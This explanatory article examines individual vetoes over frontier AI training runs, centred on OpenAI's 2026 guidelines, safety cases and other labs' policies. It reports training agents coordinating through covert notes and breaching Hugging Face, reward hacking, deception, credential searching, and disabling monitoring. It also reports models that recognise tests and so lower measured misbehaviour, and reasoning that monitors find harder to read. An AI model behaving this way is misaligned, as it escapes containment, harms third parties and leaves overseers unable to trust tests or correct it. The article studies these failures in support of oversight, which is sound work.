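# Individual vetoes over frontier AI training runs

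## What it means to veto a training run

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. A handful of companies make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model is made in one or more training runs, which are continuous jobs on a computing cluster that adjust the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output). A run lasts from launch to the last saved copy. In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for some of these runs, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Three senior leaders review each of those runs, and any of them may stop it alone, as 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

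A veto is one person's power to prevent a training run from starting or continuing, whatever the other reviewers think. A veto holder is a person who has this power under a written rule. Vetoes are one kind of stop authority, which is any recognised power to halt work in progress, whether an executive, a worker, a board or a regulator holds it.

### How a frontier model is made

In pretraining, the first stage, engineers feed the model a very large body of text, and at each step the model assigns a probability to every fragment that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next fragment more probable. Developers track progress with perplexity, which InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) explains as a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. It equals exp(−average of ln p),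 where p is the probability the model gave to each actual next fragment. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely fragments. Perplexity is a poor guide to what the model will do when given a task and tools.

Reinforcement learning (RL) follows. In an RL run the model attempts tasks, often with tools such as a command line or a browser, a grader scores each attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Models often find unintended ways to score well, which researchers call reward hacking. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, describes this as common at this stage. Unlike in pretraining, where it only predicts text, a model in an RL run also runs programs, opens files and sends requests across a network, so it can do damage outside the cluster during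 training.

Staff evaluate the model during training, usually by testing checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved partway through a run. Employees then begin using the model for practical work, and the company may eventually release it to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) groups these steps into three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The steps don't follow a strict sequence, since testing overlaps with training and one pretrained model can be the starting point for several RL runs.

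The best-documented case of harm before release is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traced most of the activity to a research model that few employees used and that the company never meant to release. The trouble began in May, when agents (copies of a model working on tasks with tools) in training runs started leaving one another notes on an internal software server. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. OpenAI took the compromised server offline on July 5 and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7. The next day agents found a new way onto the public internet, and between July 11 and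 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, looking for solutions to their test tasks. On July 20 OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in and stopped the evaluation. It stopped the model's training on July 25. The company conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

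No customer had access to the research model. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the situation to an aircraft on a test flight crashing into people who never boarded it. The article also raises the possibility that a model that helps write the code for its successors could sabotage that work, spreading harm without being released.

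### Five points at which someone can say no

Before launch, reviewers decide whether a run should begin. They can study the plan, the security of the computing environment and results from smaller models, but the model that the run would produce does not yet exist. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run in August 2026 and gathered evidence from smaller-scale training. A delay before launch need not be a safety decision. According to InfoCom, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and said the delay was independent of any safety incident.

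Reviewers first have something to test at a checkpoint, when a copy of the model is saved during training. They can examine that copy and refuse to let the run continue, and the company keeps what it has trained so far. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run, which would require a decision at checkpoints as well as at launch.

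During an alert, the decision must be made within minutes, usually by whoever is on duty. The June 27 advice was such a decision, and no senior leader needed to take part. After the breach, OpenAI told its safety, security and research teams to pause a run or evaluation if they could not show within 30 minutes that an alert was false (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Its September guidelines add an automatic pause if no one responds to a priority alert.

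Before a stopped run can restart, someone has to judge that the cause is gone, and the idle cluster creates pressure to decide that it is. The July 7 resumption came two days after OpenAI found an administrator-level compromise of its own server, and the agents were back on the internet within a day. The company had been more careful with a different model earlier in 2026. It cut off employees' access after the model misbehaved in internal use, and restored limited access only after researchers had replayed the earlier failures against new safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

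Release is the last of the five points, and for years developers guarded it best. In October 2023 OpenAI described a Deployment Safety Board, run jointly with Microsoft, that had to approve the deployment of models above a certain capability. The board did not cover earlier steps, such as whether to train a model of a given scale. The emphasis on release had not wholly shifted by May 2026, when OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applied the company's risk process to externally deployed models and only "in some cases" to models used internally.

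A veto over release alone does not cover the other four points. The research model behind most of the July breach would never have reached a release reviewer, since OpenAI had no plan to release it. Even when a release veto applies, training can continue. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model had shown more deception than its predecessor and a habit of exceeding its instructions. Yet the company hoped to put the same base model through further RL runs, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A release veto does have some influence on training, because a team that expects a refusal has a reason to train more carefully, but this applies only to models the company hopes to sell.

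A veto over training also has gaps. The Hugging Face breach happened during an evaluation, and OpenAI's September guidelines cover only RL training, not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express noted. If a company reads "training run" strictly, a leader could veto a run but leave its latest checkpoint operating in a test environment.

### What separates a veto from other powers

In principle, a veto holder accepts or rejects a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces safety cases to industries such as aerospace, nuclear power and car-making. Anthropic has adopted the UK AI Safety Institute's definition, which likewise ties the claim to "a given application in a given environment". For an RL run, the setting includes the tools the model can use and the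 sandbox (the isolated computing environment) that contains it. A newly discovered hole in the sandbox can therefore invalidate the argument even if the model hasn't changed. 卜 reported that OpenAI's guidelines call for a plan to pause every affected run if this happens. Anthropic considers a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety probably infeasible and would accept a checkable argument, ideally one that puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", so for now a veto holder may be judging something less complete.

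In an advisory review, the decision-maker may reject a negative finding. This is the power most easily mistaken for a veto. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, for example, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership "can approve or reject" its recommendations. Such advice carries some weight, since an executive who goes against it will have to answer for the result. But the model can still go ahead even if the advisers object unanimously and are right.

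"Joint approval" can mean unanimous approval or majority approval. Suppose three reviewers must each answer yes or no. Requiring unanimous approval is the same as giving each reviewer a veto, because a single no stops the run. Only one of the eight possible combinations of answers permits the run. Under majority approval, four of the eight combinations permit it, and no reviewer can stop it alone.

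Requiring three signatures is equivalent to allowing three people to object only if everybody answers. A reviewer who is on holiday blocks the run under the first rule but lets it through under the second. This matters most after launch, when the signatures are already on file and the run continues until someone objects. It also matters what people take a signature to mean. The forum post *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* proposes that four groups sign off on any risky deployment and on any decision to continue development past a checkpoint, but adds that a group's disagreement need not count as a veto. Under that reading, a signature means "I will not block this", which is weaker than "I think this is safe".

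The same post would also give each group a "big red button" to halt things immediately in an emergency until people have had time to consider. Unlike a veto, this stop is temporary. Whoever presses the button decides only what happens for the next few hours, after which someone else may take over the decision. It is therefore reasonable to give the button to many people, including junior ones, who would never get a lasting veto over a run that may have cost a lot of money.

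Another power is to dismiss the decision-maker, which is more drastic than a veto but less precise. Dismissal changes who decides, and the run continues in the meantime unless somebody also orders a halt. OpenAI's board had recently been overhauled, after the previous board ousted Sam Altman, the chief executive, when the company set out its 2023 arrangements. Under these, advisers made recommendations, Altman and his leadership team decided on releases, and the new board could reverse their decisions, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore.

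An override is a decision by a higher authority that cancels a veto or removes the person who cast it. If a company can do either quickly, its veto holders have little power. The table below compares the powers when a single reviewer or director objects and the chief executive wants to go ahead.

| Power | What happens to the run |
|---|---|
| Advisory review | It goes ahead, with the objection on file |
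| Majority approval | It goes ahead if the other reviewers outvote the objector |
| Unanimous approval | It does not go ahead |
| Individual veto | It does not go ahead, unless a higher authority overrides the veto |
| Emergency stop | It halts at once, and others decide later whether it resumes |
| Power to dismiss | It goes ahead unless enough directors agree to replace the chief executive or reverse the decision |

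### What a veto is worth

Two companies could adopt the same sentence about vetoes and get very different protection from it. The difference comes down to five questions.

1. What does the holder know? In early July the OpenAI leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the agents had built a message board, although responders had come across it on June 27. Nobody can veto a danger that has not reached them.

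2. How do the vetoes combine? Each additional veto holder can reduce missed stops, in which a dangerous run proceeds, and can add false stops, in which a safe run halts. How much an extra holder helps depends on whether that person would notice anything the others had overlooked.

3. Does the halt take effect? A model exists in many copies, and stopping one job does not stop the others. By July 23 OpenAI's staff had reported every workload of the affected model family shut down. On July 29 they found and shut down one more checkpoint.

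4. Who can undo it? The answer may be a chief executive, a board or nobody, and it may or may not be in writing. It also matters whether an override leaves a record that outsiders can see.

5. What does using it cost the holder? OpenAI's tighter security after the breach caused significant costs and delays to its frontier research, Help Net Security reported, and those costs followed a public incident that made the reasons obvious. A veto holder who acts in time may have no incident to point to, and will have to explain the bill to colleagues who saw nothing go wrong.

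## Who may stop a run under the developers' written rules

OpenAI published its guidelines on September 28, 2026. Their three parts cover technical safeguards, internal procedures, and investigations after a misalignment incident, in which a model has acted against its developers' intentions. The vetoes are part of the internal procedures and come at the end of a review that begins with a written safety case.

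OpenAI presented the contents as "initial guidelines", expected them to change, and said it was still working on a framework to codify them. It also said it was already putting the recommendations into practice internally. The vetoes therefore have a lower standing than a clause in an adopted policy, because OpenAI could withdraw them without amending any formal rule. That autumn, OpenAI fired one of the work's leaders, Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme, along with two other safety researchers. The three described their dismissal in an open letter (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

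### The safety case and its three technical parts

A team needs a safety case covering alignment training, containment and monitoring before it starts or continues a frontier RL run.

To keep alignment training from reinforcing reward hacking, people and automated tools review the training data, and agents look for flawed tasks and repair them. Developers should also tune the graders to penalise models that try to exploit the test environment, according to The Indian Express. The graders should not see the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before acting. A model rewarded for its reasoning could learn to write reasoning that scores well, which would make the text much less useful to staff who read it for signs of misbehaviour.

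The team must also measure how well this has worked. On his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz lists several methods from the guidelines, including tests run apart from training, backtesting against earlier cases and worst-case stress tests. With any of these methods, a model may behave better if it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI recommends tracking how often models recognise tests and setting "blocking thresholds", so that a high enough rate holds up the run.

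Containment covers the sandbox and the research infrastructure that hosts it. OpenAI wants developers to red-team both, attacking their own systems to find vulnerabilities first. It suggests using checkpoints from frontier runs as the attackers, after analyzing the safety of doing so. The red-teaming should extend to every service the model could access during training, such as an internet cache. This recommendation seems to draw directly on what happened in the summer, when agents left one another notes through an internal software server. Developers should also keep the agents' transcripts in write-once storage, so that neither a model nor a careless employee can alter them before an investigation.

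The monitoring system should have high recall, meaning it catches a large share of the real cases, usually with more false alarms. It must catch known types of misalignment. A priority alert goes to someone on call, and an automatic pause follows unless that person acknowledges the alert in time.

The blocking thresholds and the automatic pause can both halt a run without any senior leader's involvement. But they cannot catch a danger that nobody defined in advance, or several results that each fall just short of a threshold but look alarming together. A veto could make a difference in these situations, which a safety case is also most likely to miss because its authors work through the risks they have thought of. The guidelines include an item on whether the account of the remaining risks is complete, but Mowshowitz still worries about what he calls "the enumeration pattern". He would welcome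 full adoption of the guidelines, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence.

### The dissent report

Once the safety case is written, someone else looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk. Mowshowitz's summary also calls these dissents pre-mortems, exercises in which people imagine that a project has failed and work out why. 卜's Chinese wording leaves it unclear whether the dissenter is on the same team or another one. This matters a good deal because a teammate may share the training team's deadline and assumptions.

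The training team then has to respond, but it can simply answer that it disagrees, and the dissenter cannot hold up the run. The report matters only if one of the three senior reviewers acts on it, so it works as an advisory review attached to a veto. That is still better than an advisory review alone, because the dissenter needs to persuade only one of the three.

### The three veto holders

The case then goes to a head or vice president of research, the head of safety, and the chief scientist. 卜 reports that each has a separate veto. These are job titles, and OpenAI reorganised some of those jobs shortly before it published the guidelines.

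Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left the company in July 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, placed the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese, according to a Wired report summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). By late September the *Wall Street Journal* was describing Jain as head of safety systems. Jakob Pachocki is the chief scientist.

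It is not obvious who fills which role under that structure. If Jain is the head of safety and Glaese reviews a run as a vice president of research, one veto holder manages the other. If Glaese counts as the head of safety, her job also covers research, and someone such as Chen might fill the research role. Either way, the person who represents safety works inside, or directly under, the part of the company that trains the models.

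Chen explained the arrangement by saying that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, and that he wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models. A head of safety who has followed a run from the planning stage will probably understand it better than one who first reads about it in a finished document. But someone involved that early may also have agreed to many of the choices under review, and a veto would mean reversing those decisions in front of a manager.

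The guidelines make the senior research leaders in charge of a run answerable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews take this into account. If the research vice president who reviews the safety case is also one of these leaders, they are judging work for which they are responsible. The veto also adds little to that person's power, since a research leader can normally cancel their own project. It matters more for the head of safety, who would otherwise have to persuade someone else to stop the run.

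OpenAI says it uses performance reviews to make training teams put safety and alignment first. How well this works depends on what the reviews measure. A leader who is marked down only after an incident might gamble on a weak safety case, because most weak cases will not lead to an incident. Judging the quality of the case itself would remove that gamble, but someone would then need to assess it independently of the outcome.

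### Access for overseers, and the plan to pause

The guidelines make safety cases available to internal oversight bodies such as the SSC, the board committee that oversees safety decisions. Under the guidelines, auditors should also have enough access to check that the contents are true. Neither provision gives the oversight bodies or the auditors the power to stop the run under review.

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their first assessments concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, and OpenAI described them as "complementing our safety cases". Apollo is sending a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds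 Good Evaluators*, calls the partners credible but says the terms fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. On the terms Apollo has described, it can influence a run through what it tells OpenAI and the public. An assessor who found a serious flaw would still need one of the three executives, or someone above them, to act on it.

A veto applies to the run under review, whereas the plan to pause all affected runs deals with a new flaw that several runs share, such as a hole in a common sandbox. OpenAI wants developers to carry out that plan immediately. Mowshowitz's summary adds the ability to roll back to an earlier state of the model. The Chinese technology site ITHome reports a further requirement that developers be able to trace every use of a misaligned model, including the training data it generated and the work it graded for other models.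 Without such a record, a veto could stop one run while the model's output continued to affect other runs.

The third part of the guidelines applies after a serious incident. Researchers should look for the cause by experiment, for example by repeating part of the training with one element changed or removed, or by sampling the model's behaviour again to see how reliably the problem recurs. During the investigation, staff receive regular updates and can apply to see the original transcripts. Affected outsiders should hear about the incident as soon as possible, and the public should get the findings and a post-mortem at the end.

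The guidelines also tie the internal response to the severity of the incident. Mowshowitz objects that the severity scale should count an incident as soon as a model intends or attempts something, even if a safeguard prevents it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. His objection also matters for the vetoes, because if blocked attempts rank low, a senior reviewer may never hear that the model keeps making them and may take the absence of harm as evidence of good behaviour.

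### What the guidelines leave open

The most important gap in the description of the veto is that it includes no procedure by which the chief executive or the board could cancel one, and no rule against their doing so. Altman, who is not one of the three reviewers, could accept a veto he disagreed with, ask the reviewer to reconsider, or try to overrule it. The description does not settle whether overruling it would be legitimate.

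It is also unclear how a veto ends. On the simplest reading, a vetoed run would need a new safety case, since continuing a run requires one, and all three reviewers would then have to let it pass. This would give the other two reviewers another chance to object. Alternatively, the person who cast the veto might be able to withdraw it in private once the team has made some changes, which would put all the pressure on that person.

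A veto may leave no public record, because the duty to inform the public applies to investigations of serious incidents, and a successful veto may prevent the incident. The SSC might learn of a refusal from the safety case, if someone notes it there. Outsiders would have no way to tell whether a company's leaders had never needed to use their vetoes or had never dared to.

A veto holder may be away, or the post may be empty. Either a head or a vice president can fill the research seat, but 卜 mentions no deputy for the other two posts. Vacancies have been common in OpenAI's safety leadership. Heidecke, for example, took over in 2024 when his predecessor, Lilian Weng, left to co-found another company. If the rules require three signatures, an empty post would block new runs, and the company would be in a hurry to fill it. An empty post would not block runs if the rules only let each reviewer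 object.

The last gap is that the guidelines apply to "frontier" RL runs, but OpenAI's introduction does not say how capable a model must be to qualify. The company's August 2026 rule for unresolved alerts was more specific. Help Net Security reported that it covers all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, one of OpenAI's existing models. After OpenAI concluded on August 7 that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, it extended the rule to all use of Astra with tools. A similar threshold in the September guidelines would make it harder to avoid review by calling a run experimental. It would still leave out a less capable model trained in a badly secured environment, where the danger comes more from the environment than from the model.

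### How the vetoes fit with OpenAI's existing policy

The Preparedness Framework is still OpenAI's formal policy, and it gives the Safety Advisory Group only an advisory role. Under version 2, OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, makes the decision. The framework requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability in a tracked area. Only models that reach "Critical" also require safeguards during development, including training.

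The Safety Advisory Group gained influence in 2025. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had brought "all governance" of safety under it, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Sandhini Agarwal, a five-year OpenAI employee, chaired the group at the time. Its leadership rotates in one-year terms, which the spokesperson said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. The change came as Joaquin Quiñonero Candela stepped down as head of Preparedness, the catastrophic-risk team, and OpenAI spread that team's work across several others. A committee can survive a member's departure better than a single post can, but the change did not give the group the final decision.

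The two sets of rules could conflict. Suppose the head of safety vetoes a run, but the Safety Advisory Group considers the safeguards adequate and the chief executive agrees with the group. The run stops under the September guidelines, but the chief executive's approval would seem to be enough for it to proceed under the Preparedness Framework. One could reconcile the two by reading them to require both leadership's approval and the absence of a veto. This interpretation is safer and fits the idea of a veto better, but a reviewer could rely on it only if OpenAI wrote it down.

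In May 2026 OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the document, much of which dated back to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In the new version, OpenAI could name the three veto holders and specify who, if anyone, may overrule them.

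OpenAI's post of November 18, 2026, published seven weeks after the guidelines, does not resolve the matter. It lists safety cases among the company's new processes and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI writes that its conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the SSC, a board committee, but that sentence mentions none of the three veto holders. The omission is only weak evidence that OpenAI has dropped the vetoes, because the post covers everything from training to release, while the vetoes apply only to RL runs.

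### What other developers' rules provide

Anthropic comes closest to giving a named person a say over training. Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together decide whether a model's capabilities and safeguards allow the company to proceed. The officer is a staff member responsible for seeing that the company follows the policy, and whose duties include approving relevant training and deployment decisions. If both must agree, each in effect has a veto, although the policy does not use the word or specify what happens when they disagree. The officer also works for the chief executive.

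Anthropic also sends high-risk cases to its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*. For models able to automate much AI research, Anthropic promised an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from a model with goals of its own and explains how the company has reduced them. OpenAI later made a similar request for a safety case. The main differences are that OpenAI asks for the safety case before a run continues and lets any of three people refuse it.

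Google DeepMind gives the decision to committees. When a model reaches an alert threshold, a response plan goes to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" for approval. The policy gives three examples, joined by "and/or": the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The company can therefore choose which body decides after it has seen the problem. A committee could presumably refuse a plan that allowed training to continue, but *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes no provision that lets one member do so alone.

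Meta and xAI had less specific rules in 2025. Meta's Frontier AI Framework let a leadership team approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards, and called for development to stop if a model reached the "critical" level of risk. xAI's Risk Management Framework assigned particular dangers to "risk owners" and said that the company might temporarily shut down a system if leaving it running would make a catastrophe materially more likely. The framework made risk owners responsible for reducing those dangers but left the decision about a shutdown to the company.

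All these companies revise their policies often. The entries below for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe the 2025 versions, and later ones may assign the roles differently.

| Rule | Who proposes | Who advises | Who decides | Who can stop alone | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2026 guidelines | Training team, in a safety case | Author of the dissent report | Three senior reviewers | Each of the three | Start or continuation of a frontier RL run |
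| OpenAI, August 2026 alert rule | Monitoring system, through an alert | Automated investigators | Safety, security and research teams | No individual named; the teams are expected to pause | During RL runs and evaluations with tools |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Teams that test the model | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designate | Chief executive or designate | Release; also development at the Critical level |
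| Anthropic, 2025 policy | Teams that assess capabilities and safeguards | Internal and external reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Either, if both must agree | Further training and release |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 policy | Teams that prepare the response plan | Not specified | One or more governance councils | No individual named | After a model reaches an alert threshold |
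| Meta, 2025 framework | Research and product teams | Reviewers from several disciplines | Leadership team | No individual named | Development and release |
| xAI, 2025 framework | Risk owners | Not specified | The company | No individual named | Mainly systems in use |

In most rows of the table, the person or body that can stop a model can also let it proceed. The September guidelines are unusual because they give a veto to the head of safety, who may have no authority to order the run. The vetoes are therefore a real change in the written rules, even though two of the three holders come from the research side of the company.

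### Proposals for a wider veto

Outsiders had suggested vetoes at OpenAI before the company adopted the idea. Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, proposed one for its safety leads, whereas OpenAI's list also includes research leaders. A safety lead is less likely than a research leader to have staked a career on a particular run, and a veto is most useful to someone who disagrees with the people who want to proceed. The argument for including research leaders is that someone like a chief scientist may understand a strange training result that a safety lead would accept as normal. OpenAI's list gets some of both benefits, but Wasil's proposal would prevent the company from claiming three independent checks when two of them belonged to the side asking for permission.

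In 2023, Mowshowitz responded to the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework by proposing sign-off by four groups. At that time, OpenAI planned to test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. (Effective compute counts improvements in algorithms as well as the amount of computation.) Tests during training gave reviewers regular chances to object, but leadership kept the decision. Mowshowitz wanted reviewers to have the power to refuse at those points.

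In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* he supported this with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after its launch in 1986. He argued that his arrangement would have prevented the launch, because the engineers could only advise and the people who decided were under political pressure. The example shows why advice may not be enough when the people receiving it want to go ahead. It is weaker evidence that a veto would have worked, since the engineers would have faced the same pressure when deciding whether to use it. Requiring four groups to agree spreads that pressure so that no one bears it alone.

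He responded to the September guidelines that veto points should exist for training, use and release, and at several levels of the organisation. Ideally, he would add the board and members of the technical staff to OpenAI's three executives, so that the power does not sit at "one level of management". The worry is reasonable, because three executives who meet every week, answer to the same chief executive and read the same summaries may share the same blind spot. An engineer who works with the sandbox every day might notice something they would all miss.

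Giving staff a veto is harder than giving one to a board. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. If each of them had a lasting veto over every run, the company could train only what the most worried of them accepted. Some people would welcome that, but OpenAI is very unlikely to agree to it. A more workable version might let the staff elect one veto holder, or let a set number of employees force a review. Another would let any qualified employee stop a run for a few days. The senior reviewers would then have to give written reasons for restarting it.

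OpenAI has adopted part of that last idea. Under its August alert rule, safety, security and research teams should pause an activity themselves, but only in response to an alert. An employee worried about something the monitoring system has not flagged still has to take the concern to one of the three people with a veto.

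## What evidence reaches the person with the veto

An RL run produces far more transcripts than three executives could read, so they depend on other people and on software to pick out what matters. A concern may reach them as a test result, an alert, a passage in the safety case, a dissent report, an employee's message or an outside assessor's finding. In each case, someone can filter, delay or soften it first.

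### Warnings from employees

The most direct route is for an employee to write to an executive. Two OpenAI employees did this months before the Hugging Face breach, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), published in The New York Times on September 29. They emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The Times saw the messages. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures. Two employees also said that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, and that the company had brushed them aside or acted too slowly.

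Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that OpenAI took all security reports seriously and had internal channels for them. He added that the company had slowed some development and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. His reported reply did not dispute the emails. The newspaper disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

The emails are good evidence that a warning can reach top leadership without changing the schedule. They are weaker evidence that more monitoring would have prevented the breach, because a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 and the staff on call let the evaluation continue.

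Employees also told The New York Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. Neither man holds any of the three posts with a veto. An engineer who found a flaw in the sandbox might report it to Stuckey's staff, and someone would then have to tell a reviewer that the safety case no longer held.

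Outsiders could also have trouble getting through. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security nonprofit, said his team's report of a serious flaw stalled in OpenAI's official reporting programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company.

### How an alert loses urgency

Monitoring is meant to catch problems that people miss. In August, OpenAI expanded a monitoring system that combines classifiers with several stages of automated investigation, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The system assigns each problem a priority and pages the security team for those with the highest, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). An event may therefore pass through several automated judgements and an on-call employee before a veto holder hears of it.

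Some filtering is unavoidable. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work and simulated how Astra would have handled the last step of each. A monitor graded the results from 0 to 4, and 34 of them scored 3 or higher. Examples at that level include deleting cloud data without approval and disabling monitoring. Another 13.62% of the tasks, or about 7,400, scored 1 or 2. A reviewer who asked only for the serious cases would not see these. Most are probably harmless, such as a model overstating its success, but a behavior that later becomes dangerous may first appear among them.

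Summaries also lose information. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, received 73 flags at severity 3 or above on the same tasks, so OpenAI could correctly report that Astra had roughly half as many. But Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys. An executive who saw only the totals would conclude that the model had improved and have no reason to ask about credentials.

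Some events never trigger an alert. The New York Times reported that OpenAI reviewed its records after its containment failure in September and found other cases of unauthorised internet access that it had not detected at the time.

### Tests that the model recognises

Before a checkpoint decision, reviewers rely heavily on behavioural tests, which are much less useful if the model recognises that it is being tested.

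Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, examined a near-final version of Astra for OpenAI. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at the "xhigh" setting for reasoning effort and 50.6% at "max", compared with 27.7% at "xhigh" for the older GPT-5.5.

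The measured rate of misbehaviour can be far below the true rate if a model recognises tests. Suppose it misbehaves in a share *r* of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, the measured rate will be *r*(1 − *a*). When *a* is 0.5, the true rate is twice the measured one, so a measured rate of 0.17% would mean a true rate of 0.34%. If *a* were 0.99, the same measurement would mean a true rate of 17%. The reviewer cannot tell which correction to make, because *a* includes tests that the model recognises without saying so.

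A fall in how often a model mentions being tested isn't necessarily good news, because the measure doesn't distinguish a model that no longer notices tests from one that notices them without saying so. Forkast reported that Apollo found Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint, and warned that this was not clearly an improvement. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that assessors need deeper access, including to a model's internals, to detect awareness that the model doesn't put into words.

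The measured rate also depends on the tests. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra showed awareness in only 9.6% of cases. If the company set its blocking threshold at 30%, Astra would pass those tasks and fail Apollo's tests. Whoever picks the tests would have a good deal of control over whether the run stops, perhaps without any of the three reviewers knowing there had been a choice.

According to OpenAI's summary, Apollo had three days to test Astra for strategic deception and sabotage. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because the time was short and Astra so often recognised the tests. Rodriguez (2026), presenting an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, claimed that the testers had told OpenAI "they couldn’t tell whether Astra was safe" and that the company released it anyway. Rodriguez is right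 that these tests did not show Astra to be safe, but Apollo was commenting on the strength of its own results, not on all the evidence about the model.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), another tester, reached more definite findings. It gave Astra simulated cybersecurity tasks, and in 29.2% of runs the model attacked third-party software outside its assignment. Sol did so in 6.3%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. AISI did not know how much Astra's frequent suspicion that it was in a simulation had affected its actions.

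Both evaluations informed a decision about release. OpenAI published its guidelines on training vetoes more than three weeks after Astra came out, so the episode doesn't show a veto holder ignoring testers. A reviewer deciding whether to continue a run would probably have even less evidence, because the model is still changing and the cluster may sit idle for every day of testing.

Tests also miss failures that their designers did not foresee. In July, OpenAI wrote that the model it had withdrawn from its employees earlier in 2026 had failed in ways that its pre-deployment tests had not captured.

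### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

If tests are unreliable, a reviewer might rely more on monitoring, much of which depends on reading the model's chain of thought. OpenAI reports that the chain of thought has become less informative with Astra. The company measured monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what the model writes and does. Astra scored lower than Sol when the monitor saw only the reasoning, generally lower when it saw the full record, and higher when it saw only the model's actions. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning, which often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs.

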